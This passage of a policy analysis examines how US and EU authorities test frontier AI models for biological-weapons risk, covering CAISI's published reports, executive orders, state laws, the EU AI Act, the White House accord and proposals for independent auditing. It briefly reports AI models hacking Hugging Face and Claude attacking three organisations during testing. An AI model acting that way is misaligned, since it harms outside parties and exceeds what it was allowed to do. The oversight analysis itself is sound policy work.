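None of this testing measured dangerous knowledge directly. US AISI tested only practical research tasks and left biological weapons for later work. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called for laboratory uplift studies and acknowledged that, without them, US AISI remained "uncertain" how the model's abilities would translate into real-world risk. In the Claude report, both institutes also warned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

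The results were fairly weak as independent evidence. Anyone could run LAB-Bench's public questions on either model once it was on sale, so early access only let the government get this evidence sooner. A developer could also have trained its model on the public questions, deliberately or by accident.

Readers of the two reports in December 2024 would have concluded that the best models were still mostly below expert level in practical biology. The public saw these more reassuring results a year before UK AISI published the results of its private tests, in which models had beaten experts at written troubleshooting since mid-2024. The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, because the questions and the experts were different.

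### A new name and a job in biology

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He promised at the time that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which described it as industry's main point of contact in government (NIST, 2025). It kept testing models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), although the change looked like a turn away from safety.

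A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a clear role in biology. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, covers the relevant provisions. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies that have expertise in biology. It was also to work with national security agencies and research institutions to build new evaluations and keep them up to date. Another provision would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers.

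Hopkins welcomed all this but wanted CAISI to concentrate on dangers that could lead to a pandemic. Running dozens of tests for every kind of biological harm, as she thought the companies were largely doing, would cost too much and draw attention to lesser risks. She advised the centre to start with the outcomes that matter most, work out which abilities could lead to them, and then write the tests. She also wanted it to evaluate a few specialised biological models, such as Evo 2, which is trained on genetic sequences.

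That approach would have produced a government's own view of which biological abilities are worth worrying about, something the companies' system cards don't contain. It is unclear whether CAISI took the advice, because it has not published a biological capability test since.

Its funding was also in doubt. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the administration had proposed cutting the budgets of both CAISI and NIST while giving them central roles in its plan.

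### More than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part and give regular feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's policy.

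This arrangement gives a government most of what it needs to check a company's biology results. The government could get the model before release, without the safeguards that distort scores, and show it to people who are allowed to know what a real weapons programme involves. The arrangement is still voluntary, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations dealt with biology.

The published record was much smaller. The centre had released five reports on particular models by then, according to NIST's list of its publications. Two were on the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the other three were on Chinese models, two from DeepSeek and one from Moonshot AI. CAISI tested Moonshot's model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, software engineering, general science, mathematics and political censorship, but not on biological risk. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) describes the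 centre's work on Chinese models as comparisons with American ones and, in DeepSeek's case, research on security flaws.

The last American model for which CAISI published biological test results seems to be o1. The centre stopped publishing such results long before anyone told it to, and it published none during the period when it did most of its testing.

The focus on Chinese models may have an innocent explanation. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so CAISI needs no agreement to test one and owes its developer no confidentiality. An American company that lends out an unreleased model with its safeguards removed may well expect confidentiality in return. If so, the centre would have found it harder to publish the valuable evidence it gained from that access.

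### An executive order about hacking

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

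The classified process covers cyber capability but not biology. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but stayed below the hacking threshold would not be a covered model under the order. This may rarely matter for the strongest chatbots, which tend to be good at both biology and hacking. It matters more for specialised biological models, which could be dangerous without being useful for hacking.

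CAISI can still test for biological risk under its own agreements. But the order set up a formal process for hacking, with a threshold, a deadline and senior officials in charge, while biological testing continued to depend on a small centre and voluntary agreements that officials could rewrite.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the new process, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has undermined trust in its oversight of AI by gutting agencies and sending mixed signals about regulation.

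### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

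For biology, the instruction changed less than it might seem, because the centre had published nothing on an American model's biological skills for 18 months. It mainly reduced the chance that any of the unpublished evaluations would come out.

CAISI also continued to publish some reports. In July it released two more, both on Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes biology, but it tests the model's safeguards, not its skill.

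CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several other models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models with their public safeguards switched on, but less often than the other Chinese models. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

The test measured whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A model that gave confident but false answers could therefore look more dangerous than one that gave short, accurate ones. CAISI points out that GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone who runs their own copy can remove its refusals. Knowledge of dangerous biology matters most for such a model, and CAISI published no test of it.

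### Three directors in four months

The centre's leadership was changing at the same time. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, headed it for four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in only on 30 June, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

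Members of both parties asked what was going on. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, sent a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". He also thought the NSA's expertise was valuable, and wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, was more critical. In August he asked Lutnick why Burns and Fall had left, why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Khanna had read that the White House forced both directors out, which in Fall's case conflicts with the department's account. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to answer.

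Neither letter mentions biology. Budd wrote mainly about research and security flaws, and Khanna about Chinese propaganda and hacking. CAISI's published reports had covered the subjects of both letters, so the lawmakers knew what they stood to lose. The centre had never released its evidence on biology, which makes the loss of that evidence harder to notice.

Congress could also give the centre a firmer legal basis. Draft legislation from House Science Committee Republicans (2026), dated 22 June, would require the Commerce Department to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Officials would find it harder to close or reshape a centre on their own if it were created by law, although the law would not by itself require the centre to publish anything.

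In the autumn CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence". The centre kept its role in biology, at least on paper. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biosecurity. In late November the page's only news item was the July report on GLM-5.2.

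### Ten million dollars and a line to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who would not be named, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

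That budget limits the biology testing the centre can do. Repeating the Active Site laboratory trial, which METR estimates would cost $1.9 million, would take nearly a fifth of CAISI's annual budget, and the centre also has to cover hacking, chemical weapons and foreign models. The centre can least afford the laboratory uplift studies it called for in 2024, while running an existing benchmark costs much less.

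Some people told the Associated Press that the move towards the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House seems to value early testing, since in September it wanted American authorities to test new models before UK AISI did.

Secrecy is also easier to justify in biology than in most subjects. Officials can write more realistic tests if they use classified knowledge of weapons programmes, and they would have good reason not to publish those tests. They might also not want to reveal which American model is easiest to misuse.

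Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The risk is greatest when a result is unwelcome, such as a finding that a leading American model could help a novice more than its developer had admitted. The administration wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and part of CAISI's job is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Staff who answer to the White House may find it harder to report such a finding.

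There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding on biology. But outsiders would have almost no way of noticing if someone had, because they don't have the original results or a regular series of reports in which a gap would stand out.

The case for secrecy applies to test questions, methods and details of a model's weaknesses, but officials have withheld more than that. US AISI published its biology scores in 2024 without revealing anything dangerous. CAISI could at least disclose how many models it has tested for biological risk and whether its conclusions matched the developers' ratings. More money for the centre would help officials learn more, but it would not inform Congress if the White House still kept all of this secret.

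### What Congress has to work with

The centre's public record on biology consists of two sets of multiple-choice results from 2024, for models that developers have long since surpassed, and a 2026 comparison of how readily models answer sensitive questions. None of this shows whether current American models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some members of Congress might learn more from a classified briefing, but the public would not.

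That leaves the developers' system cards, some outside studies, and British results that don't name the models. For example, to show how close chatbots were to helping novices, the CSIS paper drew on OpenAI's reports on three products, Anthropic's reports on two, SecureBio's virology test, and remarks by Anthropic's chief executive. That part of the paper cites no federal test result, even though one of the paper's main recommendations was to fund the federal tester.

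CSIS also singled out one of the most alarming results available, from an Anthropic planning trial in which one employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 per cent. Anthropic treated 80 per cent as the mark of a substantial increase in risk, and CSIS noted that the average score was below that. A federal trial of the same model could have shown whether the 91 was a fluke, and CAISI may have run relevant tests. But CAISI published none, so policymakers had only Anthropic's account of its own trial.

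## Do laws, pledges and auditors give governments better evidence?

Governments can now require more from AI companies than they could in early 2023, but most of what they get is still the company's own account of its tests. Of the five main instruments in the United States and Europe, only the EU's AI Act lets a government demand the model and test it. California and New York can fine a company for misleading the public or breaking its own safety rules. The White House accord of September 2026 gives the government no test results, although the six companies that signed it have since agreed to hire auditors.

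| Instrument | What must the company hand over? | To whom? | Can the government run its own test? | What if the company is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Results of its safety tests, including biological red teaming | US Commerce Department | No right to the model | No set penalty for a mistaken result |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | The public; incidents and internal-use summaries go to the state's emergency office | No | Up to $1 million per violation, but not for an honest and reasonable misstatement |
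| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework, serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A full report on each model, with samples from its tests | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales; the Commission can also restrict the model |
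| White House accord (September 2026) | Nothing | Auditors report to the company's board | No | No penalty |

A company's assurances can be wrong because it lied, broke a promise, or honestly misjudged how dangerous its model is. The American state laws deal mainly with lies and broken promises. In biology, an honest mistake is at least as likely, since a company may have to judge a model from a trial with only nine people in each group.

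### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Developers of very large models had to give the Commerce Department their red-teaming results and information about their training plans and security. Until official testing guidance was ready, they had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

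This gave the federal government a legal right to results that companies had previously shared voluntarily. But officials had no right to access the model, so they could not repeat the tests they read about. A company that had run no biological tests would also have had little to report. The US AI Safety Institute's own tests in 2024 depended on separate, voluntary agreements.

The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which no later instrument in the table does. That threshold was 10²³ computing operations in training, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10²⁶, which is itself about five times what outside estimates give for GPT-4. Evo 2, the genetic model that Johns Hopkins wanted the federal centre to evaluate, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. Under a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter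 per unit, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 20 times the biological threshold. That is well below the 10²⁶ operations in California's law and the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The order therefore no longer applied when Evo 2 came out in February 2025.

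### California and New York hold companies to their own rules

California's law SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, including the risk that the model helps someone make biological weapons, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

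In effect, this makes the system card compulsory but not much more informative, because a summary can satisfy the law without giving the number of runs, the version tested or the score that would have changed the company's conclusion. Companies may also redact trade secrets and material that could endanger the public, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

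The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of report that the public does not. Companies send it a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which is valuable because the strongest models may spend months inside a company before release. They must also report each serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A high score on a biology test is not an incident under the law, so a company could learn that its model was much more dangerous than expected without having to report it this way.

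The law's strength depends on what the company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many promises to take major steps, such as pausing development, included phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

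These scores need some allowance, because nuclear operators had decades to develop their practices and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since the scoring. But vague wording also creates a legal problem. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. It is hard to see how a prosecutor could prove that a company had failed to do something it only said it might consider. The law could even reward vagueness, since a company that promises less is less likely to violate its own framework. The law's requirement that companies explain changes to their frameworks partly remedies this, because outsiders can at least see when a promise is weakened.

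The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million line and 0.01 per cent for one with $10 billion. The law's protection for whistleblowers may produce better evidence than the threat of a fine. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models hacked the company Hugging Face. A summary of test results would reveal such a dispute only if the company chose to mention it.

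The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York gives companies less time than California does to report incidents, and it creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. That office could become more useful than the rest of the law if it hires people who can read a biological evaluation critically, but it will still have to work from what companies send it.

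### Brussels can ask for the model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the law.

A company that signs the Code must give the AI Office much more than a system card. It must submit an unredacted report on each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's prompts and answers, and the AI Office can ask for more. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick the answers that best support its conclusion. An official with biological training could read them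 and see whether a score of 55 per cent came from useful advice or from lucky guesses.

The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, though a company acting in good faith can sometimes deliver it up to 15 working days later. The Commission therefore does not approve models before release. The full report stays confidential, and the public gets a summary at most. The arrangement gives the Commission better evidence but does little for legislators in EU member states, and even less for those in the United States.

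The Code also requires tests by qualified, independent outsiders unless a company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through the company's usual interface or to the source code. It may use this power when a company's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can fine a company that refuses access.

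A right to test is of little use without people who know how to run the tests. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in six parts, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contractors' work includes modelling the risks and building evaluations. The money is spread over several years and subjects, so it would not pay for many laboratory trials like Active Site's, but it could pay for private question sets and expert graders. No biological result from the Commission's own testing has become public.

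The first real test of the Commission's powers is about hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

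The outcome matters for biology because the AI Act exempts research, and most biological evaluations take place inside the company before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If the exemption turns out to be broad, the Commission could have strong powers over a model on sale and very weak ones over a more dangerous model that the company keeps for its own use. California has no power to test anything, but it would then be entitled to information that the Commission is not.

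The process has also been slow. About five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the report that a formal investigation was close. In biology, a model stays current for less time than that. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangers, including biological and chemical threats, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive all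 the reports.

None of these reports has to go to the government. The auditor's task is also narrow. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the accord's text, describes an assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had applied its threshold for novel weapons exactly as written, without asking whether the threshold was set at the right level.

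Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews on the day the accord was signed, so only the voluntary route moved forward. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that it made self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's safety failures. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment from the libertarian Cato Institute, judged it in many ways a positive step that left other questions open.

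The accord states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This gives it some value as evidence about the companies, because after signing on to outside audits, they would find it awkward to tell Congress that such audits are impossible.

The original document set no deadlines. The companies agreed to some when they met the administration's task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The December list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech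 companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) adds that the plans must cover biosecurity as well as cybersecurity.

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could range from reading policies to testing an unreleased model without its safeguards. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force had already told companies in October to report incidents. It could easily ask for the audit reports too.

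### How much should an audit be able to prove?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage of the institute AVERI and dozens of colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish serious audits from superficial ones. The levels describe how much an auditor has to take on trust.

At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and his colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it as a minimum for every frontier developer. The second level requires the auditor to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the fourth and highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to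 carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, and Brundage and his colleagues call for research and pilot projects to find out.

In the hypothetical case where a change of set-up raised a model's score from 35 to 55 per cent, a first-level auditor might rerun the questions, get about 55 per cent and confirm the score. A second-level auditor could also ask for records of earlier runs and interview staff, and would then learn about the first score and the argument over the rating. These are the facts a government most needs and a system card is least likely to include.

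Under the proposal, each audit conclusion would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would expire when the company changed the model or its safeguards enough to break them. The public would get a summary, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full report. The White House accord does not require anyone except the board to read the audit.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI models or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they stand to gain from more auditing. That is a reason to scrutinise how much auditing they recommend, but it hardly affects their description of what an auditor needs to see.

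### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. AI companies also choose who tests their models, so an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may not be invited back. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators usually get access through private contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of the testing and whether the results are published.

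Accounting has long had this conflict of interest. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires them, and auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and his colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw auditors' accreditation.

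Better evidence comes from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under this system, auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

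The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them had the most effect. It also concerned routine measurements, whereas an auditor who wanted to flatter an AI company would have to do it through judgements and omissions. Even so, it is strong evidence that auditors picked and paid by the client can mislead systematically, and that fairly cheap changes help. A similar scheme for AI could have the six companies pay into a common fund, while a government institute assigned the auditors and repeated a few of the tests.

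Under the accord, auditors report to an independent board committee, similar to the American accounting rule. The accord doesn't specify who picks the auditors, whether they can sell the company other services, or whether anyone checks their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. A government would have no particular reason to assume that an auditor hired by 31 December under none of these rules was honest and competent, even though it could be.

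### What drug approval teaches

Drug companies, too, run and pay for most of the trials of their own products. Regulators can rely on those trials because of the controls around them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees the plan before a trial on people begins, gets the data on individual patients, and can inspect the trial sites. The company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Industry fees pay for much of this review, but a company can't choose its reviewer.

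Three practices from drug regulation would transfer to AI fairly easily. A developer could give a government its test plan before seeing the results, hand over complete transcripts instead of averages, and accept inspections. Together these would fill many of the gaps in published results without requiring the government to build its own tests. They would not catch everything, since Merck was subject to similar rules and still obscured worrying data about Vioxx.

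The FDA's power to refuse approval would be harder to apply to AI models. A drug's benefits and most of its side effects appear in the patients who take it, so a trial can roughly measure both. The harm from a model's biological knowledge would come from a rare attacker, and no ethical trial can reproduce such an attack. A drug also stays the same after approval, while a company may change a model or its safeguards within weeks. The FDA's standard review takes about ten months, by which time a frontier model would be out of date. An approval system for AI would need to decide much faster and on weaker evidence.

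Financial audit is an imperfect guide for a different reason. Accountants check a company's books against detailed standards that took decades to develop, and they can ask a bank whether the money is there. AI auditors have no agreed standard for how much help to a novice is too much. They can establish facts, such as how many test runs a company did, which version of the model it tested and whether it left out a bad result. But deciding whether those facts put a model above or below a threshold takes judgement, and two good auditors might disagree. Governments would still gain a lot from audits that establish the facts, even if audits against a threshold have to wait for better science.

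### Federal research centres as testers

A government that distrusts paid auditors and lacks its own testers could use research centres that it funds. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess frontier models. These centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work almost entirely for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't need AI companies' money and have no stake in how a model is classified. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

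The proposal was written for the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409, and it names centres chosen for their experience in AI and cybersecurity. But the idea may suit biology even better. The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland is already a centre of this kind, with high-security laboratories and staff who study biological threats for the Department of Homeland Security. Its scientists could have information about real weapons programmes that no company's consultants are allowed to see.

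Such a centre would be independent of the developers but not of the government. If an administration wanted to hear that American models were safe, the centre's staff might feel as much pressure to say so as CAISI's staff do, because the centre would depend on federal contracts. It would also tend to keep its results secret. This option could therefore help officials a great deal but Congress and the public very little, unless the law required the centre to publish at least its conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor would require time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings.

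### Too few people to do the work

All of these arrangements need people who understand both dangerous biology and AI models, and the same few organizations keep appearing, as Gryphon Scientific did in the early studies. If SecureBio became an auditor, part of its work would be checking how companies used a virology test that it helped write.

There is a greater shortage of different testing teams than of testing time. If each of the six companies in the accord released a major model every two months, and each release needed the 15 working days that SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, the 36 releases a year would take 540 working days. Two or three teams could manage that, but a mistake in one team's method would then affect a large share of the evidence.

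Fifteen days may also be too few. The EU's Code treats 20 working days as reasonable for most evaluations, and a laboratory study takes far longer. Hurrying would make the shortage of biologists worse. So would the Code's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, because it lets them lawfully go without one when biologists are scarce.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that small groups pool their expertise through consortia and subcontracts, that a new programme accredit auditors, and that governments protect good-faith testers from legal action. Legal protection would help most in biology, where a realistic test can come close to breaking the law. Training more people would take longer, and the companies that met the White House task force on 3 December gave themselves only four weeks to find an auditor.
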